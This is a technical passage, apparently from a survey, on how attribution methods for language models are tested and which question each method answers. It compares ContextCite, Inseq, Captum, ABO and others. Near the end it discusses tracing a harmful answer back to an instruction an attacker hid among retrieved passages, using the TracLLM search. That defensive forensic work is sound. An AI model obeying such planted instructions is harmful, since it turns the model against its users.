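The two tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran on ContextCite each have an exact measure. Let $R$ be the recorded response, $C$ the context and $Q$ the question. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

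$$\mathrm{Drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{\setminus \text{top-}k}, Q)$$

This test gives a single point on an unscaled deletion curve. It suits a user who will read only the top few sources, but it doesn't measure how the method ranked the rest.

The linear datamodeling score tests whether attributions predict the effects of many different removals. The analyst draws random vectors $v$ and re-scores the response, as in ContextCite. The prediction for each vector is the sum of the attributions $\tau_i$ of the sources that remain. The score is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the actual probabilities and the predictions:

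$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{p(R \mid C_v, Q)\big\}_v,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i v_i \tau_i\big\}_v\Big)$$

Because the correlation uses only ranks, the result is the same whether the analyst records probabilities, log-probabilities or log-odds.

The measures differ when two sentences state the same fact. Removing either one alone causes no drop, so $\mathrm{Drop}_1$ is zero, while $\mathrm{Drop}_2$ measures the full effect of removing both. Splitting the credit equally, as ContextCite's linear model does without its penalty, gives a linear datamodeling score of 0.82 over the four possible combinations. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, so it predicts no difference between the combinations.

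Both measures assume a span-level target. When the target is a selected statement, the words before it stay in place, as the rule requires.

### What do published tests re-score?

Some published tests evaluate an explanation of the answer by re-scoring the reasoning as well as the answer, as Pan and colleagues did with FlashTrace. Suppose a prompt states a price and also asks the model to show all its working. Masking the request for working lowers the log-probability of the long reasoning text by 30 nats and that of the answer by 0.1. Masking the price lowers the reasoning by 2 nats and the answer by 3. An accurate explanation of the answer therefore ranks the price first. A test that re-scores the whole response measures a loss of 30.1 nats for the request and 5 for the price, so it marks the accurate explanation as wrong.

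Liang and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their deletion tests, because DeltaTrace explains the same full response that the test re-scores. But on Variable Tracking, the task that follows a value through a chain of variables, they measure how much of the relevant text DeltaTrace finds when it explains only the answer. The deletion score and the share of evidence found therefore come from two different attributions of the same example. The researchers also run FlashTrace with one hop for deletion and three hops for finding evidence. For either method, a single run might not achieve both results.

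Walker and Ewetz do not say exactly which text they re-scored when they tested CAGE. A paper can prevent this uncertainty by stating the first and last tokens of the re-scored text.

### Recovery of planted evidence

A second kind of test puts a known piece of evidence in the prompt and, without masking anything, checks whether the attribution gives it high scores. Pan and colleagues report the recovery rate, which is the share of relevant tokens that appear among the 10% with the highest scores. Liang and colleagues use a stricter measure for HotpotQA, where questions need several facts. They select the top-ranked sentences, up to 30% of the text, and count an example as a success only if the selection includes every supporting fact.

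These tests can use any target that the planted text should affect. Like Yin and Neubig's test with pronouns, they assume that the model relied on this text rather than on something else, such as knowledge from training.

The results also depend on which tokens the test ranks. Both teams ran IFR, which follows information through the network, on the same 100 Variable Tracking examples with two-step chains, and both selected the top 10% of tokens. IFR found 14% of the evidence in the test by Pan and colleagues and 81% in the test by Liang and colleagues. FlashTrace found 70% and 72%, so it did better than IFR in the first test and worse in the second. Liang and colleagues ranked only tokens from the body of the passage, so instructions and the question could not take up places in the top 10%. This may account for most of the change, but neither paper isolates the cause.

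### The needle-in-a-haystack stress test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, use planted evidence to test attributions on long prompts. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text, and end the prompt by asking for the password. After confirming that the model answers correctly, they attribute the answer token to the prompt. Their measure, the Hit Ratio, is the share of total attribution that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question:

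$$\text{Hit Ratio} = \frac{\text{attribution to system prompt, hidden sentence and question}}{\text{total attribution}}$$

The explained token is the first token of the reply, so there is no generated prefix. Local and prompt-conditioned attribution are therefore the same here, and this version of the test cannot detect when one is mistaken for the other.

The next table gives results for Mistral-7B. The last two columns, calculated from the published ratios, compare the average attribution per relevant token with the average per token of the unrelated text.

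| Method | Hit Ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit Ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relative score, 1,000 tokens | Relative score, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse on long prompts, since at 10,000 tokens over 90% of their attribution falls on irrelevant text. The first two columns support this, but much of the fall in the Hit Ratio occurs because the longer prompt has about ten times as many irrelevant tokens for the same few relevant ones, so even small scores add up to a large total. Per token, all the methods in the table separated relevant from irrelevant text better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000. The Hit Ratio does show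 a risk in adding up attributions over a long document, but it is less informative about whether the top of the ranking is useful.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long prompts and had the model answer questions from what remained, which is a regeneration test. With 90% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B still answered 41% of the questions correctly when tokens were ranked by gradient size, compared with 56% for AT2, 65% for ABO, and under 4% for equal scores. A gradient-based ranking therefore preserved much of the useful text, even though the gradient method had a Hit Ratio of only 1.2% on the 10,000-token Mistral prompts.

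ABO, or Attention Bias Optimization, is their own method. It adds an adjustable amount $\alpha_i$ to the attention that every head in the model pays to token $i$, before the softmax, and finds the amounts that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term favours extra attention to tokens that make the answer $y$ more probable. The second term keeps the scores of other tokens low, with $\sigma$ denoting the S-shaped logistic function. This penalty gives ABO an advantage on the Hit Ratio, which falls when a method spreads small scores over many tokens. ABO also measures the effect of attending more to a token, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

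The test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the answer. This seems true of the text's content, but the model may still use some of the tokens in its computation, as it does with attention sinks. Zhang and colleagues found that misplaced attribution gathered on punctuation and frequent words such as "the". Some of that attribution may accurately describe the computation, even though it doesn't help a person looking for the password.

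### Prompts unlike anything in training

In any deletion test, the score falls partly because the masked content is missing and partly because the mask itself affects the model, as with DeltaTrace's rows of end-of-sequence tokens. Comparing the attribution's order with random orders removes part of this problem, because every order masks the same number of tokens at each step. It does not help when masking some tokens disrupts the model more than masking others. For example, masking the marker that opens a conversation could disrupt the model more than masking any word of the question. A ranking with such markers at the top might beat random orders without identifying any relevant content.

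In 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed testing attribution methods for autoregressive models with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input meant to be more natural. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz combined with CAGE, replaces words with another language model's predictions. Walker and Ewetz used a version that can replace longer stretches of text. In the deletion test, however, they masked sentences with end-of-sequence tokens for every method, so ReAGent's more natural replacements affected only how its scores were computed.

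A natural replacement also changes what the test measures. Suppose a document gives the day of a meeting as Tuesday in two places. Masking one shows whether the model needs that statement, which it probably does not, because the other remains. Replacing it with "Thursday" may make the answer "Tuesday" much less probable, but this measures the effect of a conflicting fact rather than a missing one. If the replacement model predicts "Tuesday" from the rest of the document, the input stays the same and the test measures nothing.

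Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete whole sentences without leaving a placeholder, which they describe as a design choice. The remaining text is ordinary prose, though a later sentence may refer to something that was deleted. Madsen and colleagues trained the explained model on partly masked text. This addresses the model's unfamiliarity with masked text, but it doesn't help with an existing model. An analyst who cannot retrain the model can repeat the test with a mask, a deletion and a natural replacement, and put more trust in the features that rank highest each time.

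### Does completeness show that an attribution is right?

Completeness offers a check without any masking order. The analyst adds up the attributions and compares the total with the change in the score. Nguyen ran this check for Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, using 60 of the questions. For each answer, the residual over the generated tokens $t$ is

$$\frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - \Delta f_t\big|}{\sum_t |\Delta f_t|}$$

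Here $A_i^{(t)}$ is the attribution of input token $i$ for output token $t$, and $\Delta f_t$ is the change in that output token's score from the blank baseline to the actual input. The residual is 0 if the attributions are complete and can exceed 100% if they overshoot.

More steps approximate the integral better, so they should reduce the residual, but on OLMoE the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen traces this to the model's router, which scores the expert sub-networks for each token, keeps the best few and blends their outputs. When the choice of experts changes along the path, the score jumps, and the gradients don't include the jump. For example, a function that is 0 up to $u = 0.5$ and 1 above it has a gradient of zero on both sides, so Integrated Gradients assigns the feature zero even though the function rises by 1.

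To test this explanation, Nguyen froze the choice of experts at the one made for the actual input and let only the blending weights vary. With the choice frozen, the median residual fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. The residual was lower than with normal routing on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200. A programming error is unlikely to be the cause, because the same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, where the correct attributions are known. Two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, unstable residuals, but freezing did not make them settle at a low value.

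Freezing the routing changes what the attributions explain. Near the blank baseline, the frozen model uses experts chosen for the real text, which the actual model might not use there. The smaller residual therefore belongs to a slightly different function. For this reason, Nguyen includes routing among the things the attribution contract holds fixed, and a paper should report it along with the baseline.

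The incomplete attributions still contained useful information. Nguyen masked and restored 12 input positions in order of their attributions. These could include positions in the generated prefix, as the local target requires. This order did better than the average of five random orders for 91% of the explained tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Larger residuals went with a slightly smaller advantage, but the Spearman correlations were only −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so the residual would be a poor guide to which rankings to trust.

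A ranking can beat random order in the faithfulness test and still be far from the best one. Nguyen therefore goes too far in saying that judging these attributions by completeness would reject rankings that the test shows to be correct. Chat-template tokens received 36% of the attribution on this model, so some of the ranking's advantage over random order may come from masking template markers that the model needs to function. Comparing the ranking with random orders of the question's tokens alone would show whether it also identifies the relevant words.

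### The impossibility theorem

Completeness can also hold exactly and still be of little use. According to Nguyen, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing on certain well-defined tasks. These include detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and algorithmic recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a different decision.

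A case with one feature, simpler than the theorem itself, shows how this can happen. Compare the functions

$$f(u) = u, \qquad h(u) = 3u - 2u^2$$

Both $f$ and $h$ are 0 at $u = 0$ and 1 at $u = 1$. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, any complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 1 for either function. But at $u = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $h$ is −1, so a small increase in the feature raises $f$ and lowers $h$. Someone who needs to know which way to move the feature can't learn that from the attribution.

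Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients on OLMoE falls outside the theorem because it is not complete there. This gives little reassurance, since the theorem then implies nothing about whether the method works. Exact Shapley values do stay complete when the router switches experts, because they use only the model's scores for different subsets of features, not gradients.

The two functions also show the limits of a deletion test. Masking the feature lowers the output of both from 1 to 0, so an attribution of 1 passes the test for both. The test is right for predicting what happens when part of a prompt is missing. But neither completeness nor a good deletion score predicts the result of a smaller change, so a person who plans to reword an instruction needs to try the new wording and measure its effect.

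## Which question do existing methods answer, and which one suits a given purpose?

The settings of a software library determine which question its attributions answer. Inseq and Captum, the two main libraries for language models, answer different questions by default. Both work with PyTorch models, and Inseq takes many of its attribution methods from Captum.

### Inseq explains one token at a time

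For each generated token, Inseq applies an attribution method to the preceding text and stores a column of scores. Most current language models are decoder-only, so they read the prompt and the output so far as one sequence. For these models, the preceding text includes the generated prefix, so Inseq's default is local next-token attribution.

For encoder-decoder models, such as those used for translation, Inseq's `attribute_target` option controls whether the prefix is eligible. With a decoder-only model, Inseq logs a warning and ignores the option. The option is off by default, so the method scores only the source text while the prefix stays in place, which amounts to prompt-conditioned attribution. Inseq's *Models* documentation page warns that leaving out the prefix "does not correctly reflect the overall input importance". That is true for someone who wants to know everything the next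 word depended on, but the default suits someone asking only about the source.

Inseq lets the user set a start and an end position to explain only part of the output. In a decoder-only model, positions count from the beginning of the prompt. After a prompt of 40 tokens, numbered 0 to 39, the third generated token is at position 42, so the user sets the start to 42 and the end to 43 to explain that token alone. If the start falls inside the prompt, Inseq moves it to the first generated token. A range of positions still gives one column per token, not an attribution of the passage's joint probability.

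Inseq uses the token's probability as the default score, but also offers the logit, the cross-entropy (the generated token's negative log-probability) and the entropy of the whole distribution, among other scores. Its ready-made contrastive score is the difference between two tokens' probabilities. Inseq's *Step Functions* also lists a version for logits, which matches Yin and Neubig's score at the first position where the two texts differ.

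Gradient methods produce an attribution value for every coordinate of a token's embedding. By default, Inseq combines these values into one score by taking the length of their vector (the L2 norm), then scales each column of scores to sum to 1. A token with values of +3 and −3 therefore gets 4.2 before scaling, although the values add up to zero. The displayed scores can't be negative and don't show how large the total effect was. They also lose the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which holds for the sum of the values. The output object keeps the unscaled values for each coordinate, so a user can add them up instead.

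These maps can be hard to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that shows Inseq heat maps next to explanations written by another model. Eighteen computer science undergraduates gave the heat map a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. An automatic check confirmed 87% to 92% of the explanations' claims about the attribution results. The check can catch explanations that misread the map, but it can't detect whether the map measures what the user wants to know.

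### Captum explains a target string

Captum's interface for language models takes parts of the prompt and a target string. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The features can be the prompt's tokens or segments the user chooses, such as the name, city and occupation. The user can also group related segments, so that "Palm Coast" and "FL" are removed together.

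The default is to leave an absent segment's place empty. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* points out that its example sentence has no subject without the name, and suggests replacements such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The score then measures the effect of "Palm Coast" compared with "Seattle", not with having no city. A user can also average over several replacements.

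If the user gives no target string, the model writes up to 25 tokens, always taking the most probable one, and Captum explains those. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the default score is the log-probability, with the probability as an alternative. For every altered prompt, Captum feeds in the same target tokens and records the log-probability of each, so the output stays fixed. The result has two parts:

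- The per-token output has a row of prompt scores for each target token. This is prompt-conditioned attribution.
- The whole-sequence output has one score per prompt feature for the summed log-probability. This is span-level attribution.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method, give only the whole-sequence output.

Miglani and colleagues publish Shapley values for the target "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The last column below shows the sum of their three values for each feature.

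| Feature | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.466 | −0.264 | −0.452 | −0.250 |
| Palm Coast | 1.081 | −0.876 | −0.270 | −0.065 |
| FL | 0.607 | −0.362 | −0.351 | −0.106 |
| lawyer | 0.758 | −0.197 | 0.033 | 0.595 |
| His | 0.222 | −0.065 | −0.258 | −0.101 |

"Palm Coast" raised the likelihood of "golf" more than any other input did, but its total for the three interests is slightly negative, and only "lawyer" has a positive total. Miglani and colleagues describe the values as effects on the probability, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so the 1.081 must be an effect on the log-probability, the default score.

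The analysts chose this target string themselves. In the tutorial, the model's own continuation of the same prompt began "travel, golf, and hiking". Attributions for a supplied string explain the probability the model assigns to it, which is a legitimate use, but they don't explain what the model itself generated. Some tokenizers also put a start marker before any text they process, and Captum includes the marker's log-probability in the score unless the user tells it to skip the marker.

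Captum has a separate interface for gradient methods, which computes scores for the earlier output tokens and then discards them. For Integrated Gradients, this is equivalent to holding those tokens fixed only if the baseline contains the same tokens. An analyst can check this by looking at their scores before Captum discards them, which should all be zero.

The next table shows how to get each target from the two libraries.

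| Target | Inseq, decoder-only model | Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | Default, with the score changed to log-probability | Include the output so far among the features, and give the next token as the target |
| Prompt-conditioned | Mask one token at a time and keep only the prompt's scores | Row for that token |
| Span-level | As above, with signed and unscaled log-probability scores added up over the passage | Whole-sequence output, or the sum of the rows for part of it |
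| Total effect | Not available | Not available |

The Inseq column specifies masking because hiding the prefix's scores isn't enough for Integrated Gradients. Neither library's text interface generates new outputs for each altered prompt, so measuring a total effect requires separate code.

### What the other methods explain

The table below lists these defaults alongside eight methods. Earlier sections described how all of the methods work except ReAGent. ReAGent, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed in 2024, repeatedly replaces random parts of the text with another language model's predictions. It updates the tokens' scores according to how much each replacement lowers the probability of the original next token.

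| Method | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseq (default) | Probability of each generated token | Nothing | Prompt and generated prefix |
| Captum (default) | Log-probability of the target string and of each token in it | Target string | Chosen parts of the prompt |
| ReAGent | Probability of the next token | Nothing | All text before the token |
| HETA | Curvature of the token's log-probability plus a KL divergence, weighted by attention | Nothing for one token, the recorded output for a passage | All text before the token, or the prompt for a passage |
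| ContextCite | Log-odds of the recorded passage | Recorded output | Sentences or words of the context |
| AT2 | Predicted effect of removing sources on the recorded passage | Recorded output | Any earlier text the user divides into sources |
| CAGE | Sum over paths of each sentence's share of attribution | Recorded output | All earlier text at each link, the prompt in the final result |
| FlashTrace | Size of contributions to the model's internal vectors | Recorded output | Prompt, directly and through the reasoning |
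| DeltaTrace | Log-probability of the recorded response | Recorded output | Chosen tokens of the prompt |
| MExGen | Log-probability of the recorded output, or similarity to a new one | Recorded output in the first case, nothing in the second | Parts of the prompt |

The "score" column fits HETA, CAGE and FlashTrace badly because their importance values don't add up to a change in any output score. Only a separate test can connect those values to such a change.

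Nguyen also classifies several of these methods and groups Inseq and Captum as tools that typically explain a single next token and can assign scores to the generated prefix. This is right for Inseq with a decoder-only model but wrong for Captum's default. The Captum paper Nguyen cites defines the score as the summed log-probability of the target string given the prompt. A user can make Captum score the prefix only by supplying it as part of the input.

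CAGE is harder to place because it has two stages. It first scores all earlier text for each generated sentence, then passes the credit back to the prompt. The two versions of Nguyen's paper classify it differently, and each classification fits one stage. The first version groups CAGE with ContextCite, as a method that explains the final output with only the prompt eligible. The second treats it as span-level with the prefix eligible. The first version also gives CAGE's score as the joint probability of the sequence, but CAGE multiplies shares along paths, so its final scores don't divide that probability.

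AT2 can answer more than one question, depending on which sources the user chooses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the task as finding which preceding tokens influenced a generated sequence. AT2 explains the output by the prompt when the sources are sentences from a document, and by the model's own earlier text when they are sentences from its reasoning.

### Do the methods really disagree?

Nguyen argues that many disagreements about attribution in language models come from unstated differences in the question being asked, not from the algorithms. The evidence in earlier sections supports a modest version of this. Fixing the prefix or changing the score considerably changed how the same method ranked the prompt tokens. FlashTrace's large lead over IFR on programming exercises also came largely from explaining the whole program instead of its last line.

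Two analysts can agree on all five parts of the contract and still get different scores, for several reasons. The conclusion in the first version of the paper, that these methods no longer conflict once their contracts are named, is therefore too strong.

- Redundant features: leave-one-out deletion and Shapley values treat repeated facts differently.
- The reference input: none of the contract's five parts names the baseline, although one could argue that it belongs to the question.
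- The way coordinates are combined: for Integrated Gradients, Inseq's default takes the length of each token's vector, whereas Captum adds up its coordinates. The same method can therefore rank the same tokens differently in the two libraries.
- Approximation error: AT2, sampled Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can all miss the exact values that they estimate.

Methods can still differ greatly when they answer the same question. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gradient times input did far better than Integrated Gradients on one model, although both methods explained the same words and could credit the same text. Nguyen's experiments use only Integrated Gradients, so they can't show how much of the disagreement between methods comes from their answering different questions. Running several methods on the same outputs, first with their usual settings and then with matched ones, would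 measure this directly.

When two attribution maps conflict, it makes sense to match their settings first. If the maps still differ, the masking test for the target being explained can show which ranking better predicts the effect of removing features.

### Matching the target to the purpose

Suppose a reply gives the day of a meeting as Thursday, but the document in the prompt says Tuesday. To debug the error, an analyst should start with local attribution and use "Tuesday" as the foil, since both words fit the grammar. The attribution must include earlier output as well as the prompt, because the model may have copied "Thursday" from earlier in its own reply. If an earlier "Thursday" scores highly, the analyst should repeat the calculation for the first "Thursday" in the reply. Once no earlier output explains the error, the analyst can look for its source in the prompt.

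Checking whether a generated claim relies on a source document calls for span-level attribution. The span should cover the whole claim, with the words before it held fixed and scores assigned only to parts of the document. ContextCite and Captum can both compute these scores, but a low score doesn't rule out support. The model may know the fact from training, in which case removing the document changes little even though the document supports the claim. A high score doesn't show support either, so someone still has to compare the claim with the highest-scoring sentences. If the only question is whether the document supports the claim, comparing the two is enough, without attribution.

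An investigator looking for the passage behind a harmful or manipulated answer can also start with the recorded answer, since that is the evidence available. The cause may be one instruction that an attacker hid among thousands of retrieved passages. TracLLM, which Yanting Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a method for searching such long inputs. It divides the text into groups, scores each group with an existing method such as Shapley values, keeps the most influential groups and splits them again until single passages remain.

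In a simple version of this search over 1,024 passages, the investigator scores eight groups of 128, keeps the top four, splits each in half and repeats. By the eighth round the groups are single passages, and the investigator has scored 64 groups instead of 1,024 individual passages. The search can miss a harmful passage if its group ranks low in an early round. If an attacker has planted the same instruction twice, Shapley values are safer than leave-one-out deletion.

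If the model repeated the hidden instruction in its reasoning, the investigator should include the reasoning in the span or trace the influence back with a method such as CAGE. Either approach identifies passages that may have caused the harmful behaviour. Removing one of these passages and generating new answers shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

The right method for analyzing a chain of reasoning depends on what the analyst wants to know. Resampling from a sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, measures whether that sentence changed the outcome. AT2 takes less compute and estimates which sentences of the recorded reasoning influenced the final answer. CAGE and FlashTrace help narrow down which parts of the prompt influenced the reasoning. The analyst then removes those parts and lets the model reason again.

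Someone who wants to predict the effect of editing a prompt should make the edit and generate new outputs. When the answer is a single token that the model writes immediately, re-scoring that token under the edited prompt is enough, because the probability of "Positive", for example, is how often the model would write it when sampling from its unadjusted probabilities.

Even in that simple case, an attribution score may not be the effect of the planned edit. Miglani and colleagues asked a model to classify a favourable film review and used Shapley values to score four example reviews in the prompt. All four examples made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. The most harmful, at −0.275, was itself a favourable review labelled "Positive". Deleting that example would not necessarily bring an improvement of 0.275, because a Shapley value averages an example's effect over prompts with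 different subsets of the other examples. The user only needs the effect when all three others are present, which one more run without the example would measure directly. The values also come from a single review, so the user should test the edit on many.

### What to report with attribution scores

A reader needs the following details to know which question a set of scores answers and to repeat the calculation:

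1. The model, the full prompt with its template tokens, the output, and whether the model wrote that output or the analyst supplied it.
2. The first and last tokens explained, and the score.
3. What stayed fixed, including expert routing if the analyst froze it.
4. The eligible features and how the analyst grouped them.
5. The attribution method, the baseline or replacement text, and the number of steps or samples.
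6. How the scores were combined, whether they keep their signs, and any scaling.
7. The faithfulness test and its result.

The running example, with the fact K and the formatting cue F as features, can serve as an illustration. Masking F lowers the probability of the recorded output A A from 0.855 to 0.63, and masking K lowers it to 0.45. Suppose that masking both lowers it to 0.30. The report could then read:

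> The scores explain the output A A, which the example model wrote after the prompt given above. Each score is the drop in the natural log-probability of both words together when a mask replaces one feature (leave-one-out deletion). Only K and F are eligible, and the output and the rest of the prompt stay fixed. K scores 0.642 and F scores 0.305, with signs kept and no scaling. As a test, masking both features lowers the log-probability by 1.047, while the two scores add up to 0.947. The scores do not estimate how often the model would write A in new outputs.
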